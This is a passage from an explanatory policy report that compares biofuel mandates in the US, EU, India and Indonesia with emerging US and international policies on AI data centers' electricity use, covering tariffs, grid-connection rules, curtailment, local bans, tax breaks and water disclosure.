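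The Commission responded in April 2026 with a regulation that used newer data to add soybeans to the high-risk list. Biofuels International's *European Commission moves to phase out palm and soy-based biofuels by 2030* describes an earlier draft that set limits of 71.4% for 2025, 42.8% for 2027 and 14.3% for 2029. These limits shrink the allowance by the same amount each year until it reaches zero in 2030.

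On July 8 the European Parliament (2026) rejected the regulation by 388 votes to 248. In its resolution, Parliament accepted the schedule for palm oil but objected that the Commission had measured soybean expansion from 2014 instead of 2008. The dispute shows how much can depend on a threshold, because soybeans were only two percentage points below the limit in 2019 and estimates of land conversion are rarely that precise.

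The environmental group T&E warns that the vote could expose the EU to billions a year in retaliation from Indonesia, according to Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026). The vote doesn't protect soybean fuel everywhere, since France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands are already phasing it out, according to T&E's *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026).

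### Why certifying a farm doesn't stop displacement

Since 2009 the EU has also required proof that biofuel crops did not come from land that was forest or other protected land in January 2008. Private auditors check farms and issue certificates. These checks can keep a fuel company from buying directly from a newly cleared plantation, but they don't prevent indirect land-use change.

Suppose an old plantation produces 100 tons of palm oil a year for cooking. A European fuel company buys all of it, with a certificate confirming that no one has cleared the land since 2008. The cooks still want 100 tons, so someone clears forest for a new plantation and sells the oil to them. The certificate is accurate, but the fuel company's purchase still led to the clearing. To prevent this, certification would have to cover cooking oil, animal feed and every other use of the crop.

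Another EU certificate is meant to address displacement by covering only extra production, from yields that rise faster than the usual trend or from land that no one was using. This is a sounder principle, but an auditor has to estimate what the farm would have produced otherwise, and a farmer who was going to buy better seed anyway has an incentive to claim the higher yield as extra.

For crops grown in the United States, the EPA doesn't check individual farms. It treats the crops as coming from existing farmland as long as the country's total agricultural land stays below its 2007 level of 402 million acres. That figure includes pasture and conservation land, so a farmer can plow up grassland for corn without changing the total. The test also can't detect the increase in cropland that Lark and colleagues estimated, because they compared cropland with what it would have been without the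 law.

### The cellulosic fuel that never arrived

Congress expected technology to resolve much of the conflict with food. Of the 36 billion gallons planned for 2022, 16 billion were to be cellulosic fuel, made from straw, wood, grasses and other plant fiber that people can't eat. In 2025 the supply was 1.21 billion gallons (measured by the energy in ethanol), under 8% of that target. Even that figure overstates the technology's success, because most of the supply was gas from landfills and other waste, used in trucks that run on natural gas.

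Plant fiber is much harder to turn into sugar than corn starch. A mill has to break it apart with heat or chemicals before enzymes can work on it. Straw is also bulky to collect and store. Three large American plants, owned by Abengoa, POET-DSM and DuPont, opened in 2014 and 2015. At full capacity, they together could have made about 75 million gallons a year, less than 0.5% of the target. All three stopped production within about five years.

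The mandate also gave investors less security than it appeared to. If the EPA expects less cellulosic fuel than the law requires, it must lower the requirement to match. It cut the 2010 requirement from 100 million gallons to 6.5 million, and the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion credits to 1.21 billion. These cuts protected motorists from paying for fuel that didn't exist. But a company that failed to build a plant faced no penalty, and neither did the fuel suppliers that were supposed to buy its fuel. The EPA now acknowledges that cutting requirements after the fact can discourage investment.

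A guaranteed market worked for corn ethanol because companies already knew how to make it. Research money and loans for the first few plants might have done more for cellulosic fuel than a large target. Without cellulosic fuel, most of the growth in the mandate has come from vegetable oils and animal fats, which have other uses.

### Releasing grain from fuel in a shortage

In 2011 ten international organizations, including the World Bank, the IMF and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, advised the G20 governments to stop subsidizing and mandating biofuels. If that was impossible, they wanted plans for relaxing the rules when food markets were tight. The G20's agriculture ministers agreed to share more information about harvests and stocks but did not commit to either step on biofuels. When drought hit the United States a year later, the EPA's waiver process was the only tool available.

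The agricultural economist Brian Wright proposed that a government pay distilleries a yearly fee for the right to call on their grain in a shortage. If the shortage reached an agreed trigger, such as a certain price, the distilleries would stop production and sell the grain for food or feed. Grid operators have similar contracts with factories that agree to switch off at peak times. Distilleries would join voluntarily and know the terms beforehand, so they would have less reason to lobby Washington against each release of grain.

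The amounts needed are plausible. After the 2012 drought, American corn exports fell by 0.8 billion bushels, while distilleries used 4.6 billion. About a third of the corn used for ethanol returns as animal feed, so replacing the lost exports would have meant releasing roughly a quarter of the distilleries' corn. The contracts would work only if the government relaxed the mandate by the same amount. Otherwise fuel suppliers would buy the missing ethanol from other distilleries, which would need more corn. The fees could also be high, because a distillery that stops for months still has loans and wages to pay. No major biofuel producer appears to have adopted the idea.

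After poor rains in 2023, India's government stopped selling rice from public stocks to distilleries and restricted ethanol made from cane juice. It did this by order, without paying distilleries in advance. The restrictions left more rice and sugar for food. But the government kept its target of 20% ethanol in gasoline, so distilleries turned to corn. India went from exporting corn to importing it in 2024, and poultry farmers complained about the price of feed.

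### How mandates gained defenders

The American mandate has outlasted the schedule Congress wrote for it. Since 2023 the EPA has set the amounts itself. The law requires it to consider food prices and crop supply, among other factors, but does not specify how much weight to give each. The law sets a minimum for biodiesel and for the share of advanced fuels, but none for corn ethanol. The agency could therefore have lowered the 15-billion-gallon level for corn ethanol, but has kept it for every year through 2027.

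One reason is that many businesses now depend on the mandate. Biodiesel producers and farm equipment manufacturers opposed Texas's 2008 waiver request, according to Truckinginfo's *EPA Keeps Biofuels Levels in Place After Considering Texas Request*. The meat industry, by contrast, urged governors to request the 2012 waiver, according to The Hagstrom Report's *EPA denies renewable fuel standard waiver requests* (2012). Meat companies lose money when corn is expensive, but a collapse in ethanol demand could put ethanol producers out of business, so the producers have more reason to make the mandate their main political cause.

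Land prices make repeal even harder. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock described a "transitional gains trap", in which later buyers of an asset pay for a subsidy through a higher price, so they earn only a normal return but would take a large loss if the subsidy ended. A farmer who borrowed to buy Iowa cropland in 2012 is in a similar position. Ending the mandate wouldn't recover the money from whoever sold the land.

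The latest American decisions mostly increase demand for biofuels. DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes renewable fuels volumes for 2026-2027* gives total requirements of 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027, in ethanol equivalents. Diesel made from oils and fats must supply at least 5.33 billion actual gallons in 2026, up from a minimum of 3.35 billion in 2025, although companies were already selling more than the 2025 requirement. The EPA also wants to reduce the credit for imported fuels and feedstocks starting around 2028, which would favor American soybean growers. It had proposed halving the credit immediately but postponed the cut after companies warned of disruption and higher fuel prices.

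Small oil refineries have won exemptions from the federal biofuel requirements, and biofuel producers have pressed the EPA to reassign the exempted amounts to other fuel suppliers. DTN's *RFS Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency considered reassigning anywhere from none to all of the exempted amounts for 2023–25 and settled on 70%. It then granted 29 more exemptions for 2025. AgWired's *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation* (2026) reports that on October 13, 2026, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin proposed at an Iowa ethanol plant to reassign all of the additional amount. This would add 770 million credits to the requirements for 2026 and 2027, or for 2027 alone. The proposal was still pending on December 4, when EconoTimes reported that fuel retailers were urging the EPA to approve it. Retailers that blend biofuel can earn credits and sell them, so they also benefit from the program.

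In Europe, UFOP opposed listing soybeans as high-risk even though its members grow rapeseed, which competes with soybean oil. Biofuels International's *UFOP warns EU against ‘misguided’ high‑iLUC classification for soy* (2026) reports UFOP's argument that the Commission misunderstands what drives the soybean and rapeseed markets. The group may also worry that rapeseed could be listed next.

### Farm income and energy security

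Supporters also judge these policies by other goals. Zeldin said the new American requirements provide a larger and more reliable market that strengthens "farm income and rural economies", as quoted in RFD-TV's *EPA Finalizes Long-Awaited “Set 2” Renewable Fuel Standards*. The trade group Clean Fuels Alliance America cites EPA analysis that American farmers can supply the crops, according to KXEL's *Clean Fuels* (2026).

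Biofuel policy has raised farm income, but part of the gain is a transfer from livestock farmers and shoppers, and landowners keep much of it. Even if farmers can supply enough crops for biofuel, other buyers may still pay more for them.

The energy-security case for biofuels is stronger in principle, because home-grown fuel keeps flowing if a war interrupts oil shipments. The benefit is modest, because ethanol provides only around 7% of the energy in ordinary American gasoline. Drought can also interrupt the ethanol supply, as it did in 2012. The EPA puts a dollar value on the 2026–27 rule's costs and energy-security benefits but not on its effects on food or land, so its analysis can't show whether the rule is worthwhile overall.

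This argument carries more weight in Indonesia and India, which import much of their oil. Indonesia's government has planned to raise the share of palm-based fuel in diesel from 40% to 50%, which would cut diesel imports further but take more palm oil off the world market. India reached its 20% ethanol target in 2025, five years ahead of the original date. It resumed selling rice to distilleries once public stocks had recovered, with an allocation of 5.2 million tons for 2024–25. That much rice could provide about 24 million people with 2,100 calories a day for a year. In September 2025 India lifted its remaining limits on ethanol from sugarcane for the following season.

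## The policy record on data centers so far

No government requires anyone to buy AI services, so policy on data centers has mostly dealt with who pays for their power, who supplies it, who loses power in a shortage and where companies can build. Most of the measures date from 2025 or 2026. There is some evidence on how developers have responded, but almost none on how the measures have affected household bills.

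### Making data centers pay: the AEP Ohio tariff

Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, to create a large-load tariff for data centers (PUCO, 2025). The order adopted a settlement among the utility, the regulator's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (which represents households) and others. A new data center must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. It must also show that it can afford this, and pay an exit fee if it leaves early. New data centers under 25 megawatts are exempt, as are existing customers for now, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*.

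A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays as if it used 85. OK Energy Today's *Ohio forces data centers to pay* (2025) describes the rule as putting 85% of a data center's power needs on its operator instead of on consumers. That is misleading, because the operator pays for all the power it uses, and 85% of the reserved capacity is only the minimum it is charged for.

In the earlier example of a hypothetical utility, a data center that closed left other customers owing $400 million a year. An 85% minimum payment would cut that to $60 million and lower their rate from $124 to about $120.60 per megawatt-hour. This protection ends when the contract expires or the company fails, but power lines last for decades. AEP Ohio also mainly delivers electricity that other companies generate, so its tariff covers delivery costs and does little directly to address higher wholesale or capacity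 prices.

The tariff's clearest result so far is a much shorter queue. Before the tariff took effect, 50 customers had asked for 30 gigawatts (GW), about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Developers then requested formal studies for 13 GW at 36 sites, and by February 2026 they had signed agreements for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

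More than half of the queue disappeared at the first step, which required a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. The fee is trivial next to the cost of a data center, so it can't have stopped a serious project. The prospect of a long contract may also have deterred some developers, but many of the requests were probably speculative or duplicates of requests elsewhere. The second drop, from 13 GW to 5.6 GW, is harder to interpret. AEP Ohio credits the tariff with removing "tire kickers", but some developers may have taken real projects to other states.

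Data center companies objected to the tariff's up-front costs. The Data Center Coalition told the radio station WYSU (2025) that it was "very disappointed". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed a rival proposal that would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed to the state's supreme court, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). It argued that a utility shouldn't single out one industry and that AEP Ohio's 30 GW forecast was speculation. The shrinking queue suggests the manufacturers were right about the forecast, but the tariff revealed the problem. Their objection to singling out one industry is stronger, because a steel mill that reserved 100 megawatts and then closed would leave the same unpaid costs. This is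 a reason to base such tariffs on a customer's size instead of its industry.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the grid upgrades they need and to build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" generation, according to the American Public Power Association. The technology news site TechInformed reports that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, pay those rates whether or not they use the power, and make backup generators available in emergencies.

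The pledge is voluntary, and Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. A household whose bill rises can't enforce it. Its promises become binding only when a company writes them into a contract with a utility or a regulator puts them in a tariff. Four of the seven signatories had opposed the Ohio settlement, which does much of what the pledge describes, though they may have objected to its terms rather than its principle.

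David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, described the pledge as a promise that new data centers would not raise residential electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The companies cannot guarantee this by paying their own costs, because their demand can still raise the wholesale price.

The seven signatories are also the companies for which there is the least evidence of harm, since the Harvard and Pennsylvania study linked higher household rates only to colocation centers. None of the seven is mainly a colocation firm, though some rent space from such firms.

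### Requiring new power plants

A data center's promise to bring new generation helps other customers only if that generation would not have been built anyway. Suppose a developer is about to build a 1-gigawatt gas plant to sell power on the market. A data center of the same size contracts for all of the plant's output and counts it as new generation. Demand has risen by 1 GW, but supply is the same as it would have been, so prices rise as much as if the data center had brought no generation. The contract gives the plant's owner a dependable buyer and lets the AI company say it kept its promise, but it doesn't help other customers.

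In PJM's region, investors have added little capacity even with prices at the cap, so a long contract from an AI company probably leads to extra supply there. This is less certain in Texas, where companies were already building quickly. Gas turbines are also in short supply, so when one goes to a data center, a power company may have to wait longer for its own.

PJM tried to make new data centers either bring their own power supply or accept cuts. Its plan would have let it reduce power to data centers that opened after June 1, 2027, without their own supply whenever the grid neared an emergency, according to Utility Dive. On October 9, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection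 plan*.

According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the decision left the matter largely to the states. But a data center in one state raises prices across PJM's region. Each state has a reason to leave strict rules to the others, because a state that adopts them may lose projects and tax revenue to its neighbors, while all 13 states share the benefit of lower demand.

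PJM also planned a one-time purchase of emergency capacity to cover a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts. It would have offered power plants contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, according to the American Public Power Association. At that price, covering the full shortfall would cost about $1.4 billion a year, less whatever the plants earned in ordinary auctions. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) reduces the target by any new supply companies have already contracted for, to avoid buying it twice.

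PJM wanted the states to decide which customers would pay. Its board warned that without state rules it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned", according to Utility Dive. FERC's doubts about how PJM would divide the cost led to the postponement described earlier. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

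The delay may therefore have saved customers from paying until the 2040s for plants they don't need. But if forecasts rise again, the region will have lost several months.

### Cutting data centers' power use in a shortage

During a cold snap in January 2026, the US energy secretary authorized PJM to make data centers and factories run their backup generators to free grid power for homes and hospitals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). Texas gave its grid operator similar but permanent authority in Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. The law applies to customers of 75 megawatts or more, whatever their industry. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the operator cut their power during an emergency, and the operator can order large customers with backup generators to run them.

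If this works, new data centers shouldn't make blackouts more likely for anyone else, because the operator can remove the demand they added. This measure does nothing about the many hours when power is expensive but not scarce enough for an emergency. Emergencies are rare, so it could take years to learn how well the law works.

The law also sets a study fee of at least $100,000 and makes developers disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. At the end of 2025, before regulators had finished the detailed rules, companies were still asking to connect more than 200 GW, over twice the state's record demand.

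Data centers could also lower everyday costs by moving some of their work to cheaper hours. In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) simulated Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West in 2030 with a model that finds the cheapest set of power plants to build, close and run. They assume data centers typically run at about 80% of capacity, which leaves 20% for catching up on work delayed when power is expensive. The simulations vary how much work can move and whether it can move by one hour or up to 24.

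The published version of *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026) found that flexible data centers reduced total costs in every scenario. Compared with the same data centers running at a constant rate, the savings reached 5% in Texas, 4% in the Mid-Atlantic and 2% in the West. Savings that large would require data centers to move more than 20% of their electricity use, and sometimes about half, according to MIT Sloan's *How data centers can better manage energy use* (2026). Household bills might fall by less, because the savings are for the whole power system and the model assumes perfect coordination of every plant and data center.

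The effect of flexibility on carbon emissions depends on the region. In Texas, where wind and solar supply 54% of electricity in the model, flexibility cut emissions by up to 40%. Data center growth had raised emissions by 58%, so a 40% cut would bring them to about 5% below the level without that growth. In the Mid-Atlantic, emissions rose by up to 3% because steadier demand let coal plants run at 59% of capacity instead of 50%. When Knittel and colleagues assumed that wind and solar were 30% more expensive in Texas, the emissions benefit disappeared.

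High prices alone probably won't persuade AI companies to be flexible about their power use, because power is a small part of their costs. Knittel suggests offering technology companies faster grid connections in return for flexibility, and thinks they would accept. A data center that cuts its power use by 20% for four hours a day, and never makes up the work, loses about 3% of its computing. At that rate, it would take 30 years to lose as much as it would by waiting one more year for a connection.

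### Pauses, bans and ballot measures

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 and in 2023 chose four energy-efficient projects totaling about 80 megawatts. The pause gave officials time to set standards and pick the projects they wanted. But developers built rapidly across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were already cheaper. Johor's government later began rejecting some applications to protect its own water and electricity supplies.

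In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to favor data centers that could run their own generators, reduce their use when asked or locate where the grid had room. The national grid operator has since accepted almost no new data centers around Dublin. Even so, data centers' share of Irish electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, largely because those with existing contracts kept expanding. A restriction on new connections can take years to slow growth if companies have already reserved a lot of power. A policy the regulator adopted in December 2025, which is too recent to judge, requires large new data centers to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

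In the United States, local opponents of data centers have had more success in local votes. On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
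| Approved other limits, including two nonbinding statements | 7 |
| Rejected measures that favored data centers, seven of them nonbinding | 13 |
| Rejected a proposed limit | 1 |

One of the other limits, in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Three more local votes are due in December. The results so far show that opponents can win elections by wide margins, but they don't measure national opinion, because these questions reach the ballot mainly where a data center has already caused a dispute.

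Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that anger over utility costs and pollution contributed to the results, and that Black environmental organizers had fought such projects for years. A local ban can protect a town from pollution, noise and new demands on its water, but it does little to hold down the town's electricity bills. Eleven of the 17 bans were in Ohio, which is part of PJM, and if a rejected data center opens elsewhere in PJM's region, the town still pays the higher capacity price. The town also gives up the tax revenue, which can be very large, as in Loudoun County, Virginia.

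### Tax breaks

While some towns ban data centers, most states offer them tax breaks, usually an exemption from sales tax on equipment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that the cost of the Texas exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas in November, has called for ending the exemption. Virginia's exemption cost about $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

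These exemptions are large compared with an AI company's power bill. Exempting the $30 billion of computing hardware in Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt data center from the 6.25% state sales tax in Texas saves almost $1.9 billion, enough to pay for more than three years of its electricity. The company saves on sales tax again when it replaces its chips.

Supporters argue that the exemptions bring in investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the exempt investment would not have come to the state without the tax break. That may well be right, but most of those data centers would probably have gone to another state, so the exemptions influence where companies build much more than how much they build. If all states ended their exemptions at once, they would collect more revenue and lose few projects, but a state that acted alone could lose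 many. The vote in Perry, Ohio, offers a compromise by requiring developers that seek certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

### Water and disclosure rules

A 2025 Minnesota law ended the sales-tax exemption for data centers' electricity but extended the one for their equipment. It also requires large developers to consult state officials about water before applying for a permit, so that officials learn about any shortage before anyone starts to build.

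Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. The public sees only combined figures. These are useful for national estimates but don't show whether a particular town has enough water. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to tell their water suppliers how much water they expected to use.

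Operators say that detailed figures could reveal business secrets. This argument is stronger for details of a data center's computing equipment than for its water use on the hottest day, which the local utility needs for planning.

### Federal rules on grid connection

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for connecting data centers and other large customers. It told them to address five issues, including faster studies, new services for flexible customers and ways to prevent data centers' costs from shifting to others. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders themselves don't change any rates. They also don't cover areas without a regional operator, although FERC could still act there, according to the law firm White & Case.

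Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM doesn't settle who pays to upgrade the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A data center may pay for its own substation, but its demand may also require a new line far away, and utilities usually spread the cost of such lines over many customers.

The grid operators filed their proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, requirements to bring new capacity, and clearer information about costs. It is too early to know which proposals FERC will accept.

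Connecting data centers to the grid faster could help or harm existing customers. In Crampes and Estache's model, these customers lose from the time a data center starts running until new power plants do. Connecting data centers sooner lengthens that period unless power plants also connect sooner or the data centers agree to cut back their electricity use. PJM's joint review could help with this, but it can't speed up the delivery of gas turbines.

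### The nearest biofuel policies

None of these sources compares data-center policies with biofuel policies. The table gives the nearest match for each.

| Data-center policy | Nearest biofuel policy | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariffs | None; distilleries paid the market price for corn | Electricity bills include shared fixed costs, which a regulator can assign to particular customers |
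| Promises or rules to bring new power | EU certificates for extra crop production | Connection records can show whether a plant is new, though not whether someone would have built it anyway |
| Curtailment | Mandate waivers, and Wright's proposed contracts with distilleries | Data centers can cut back within minutes, but the freed power can't be stored for long or shipped far |
| Pauses and bans | China's halt to new grain distilleries | China's halt covered the whole country, while a town controls only its own land |
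| State tax exemptions | The federal tax credit for blending ethanol | States compete for data centers, so one that acts alone can lose projects |
| Disclosure rules | The G20's agreement to share data on harvests and stocks | Water shortages are local, so national totals are less useful |
| Grid connection rules | The 10% limit on ethanol in ordinary gasoline | The gasoline limit was much the same everywhere, while each grid has a different amount of room |

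The history of the ethanol tax credit suggests that ending tax breaks would do little by itself to reduce AI's electricity use. Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2011, but fuel companies kept blending about 10% ethanol into gasoline because the mandate remained and ethanol was still valuable as an octane source. No mandate requires the use of AI, but companies want computing enough to pay far more for power than they do now. Ending tax breaks and charging data centers their full costs would mostly change who pays.

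Data centers also give fewer local people a financial reason to defend them. Ethanol raised the price of corn for every grower in a farm state, including those who never sold to a distillery. Most of a data center's local benefit is tax revenue, which a tax break can shrink, and a few landowners receive very high prices for their land. This may partly explain why voters turned against data centers within a few years, while the ethanol mandate has kept its support in farm states for two decades. But a local government that comes to depend on revenue from data centers could defend them as firmly as farm states defend ethanol.
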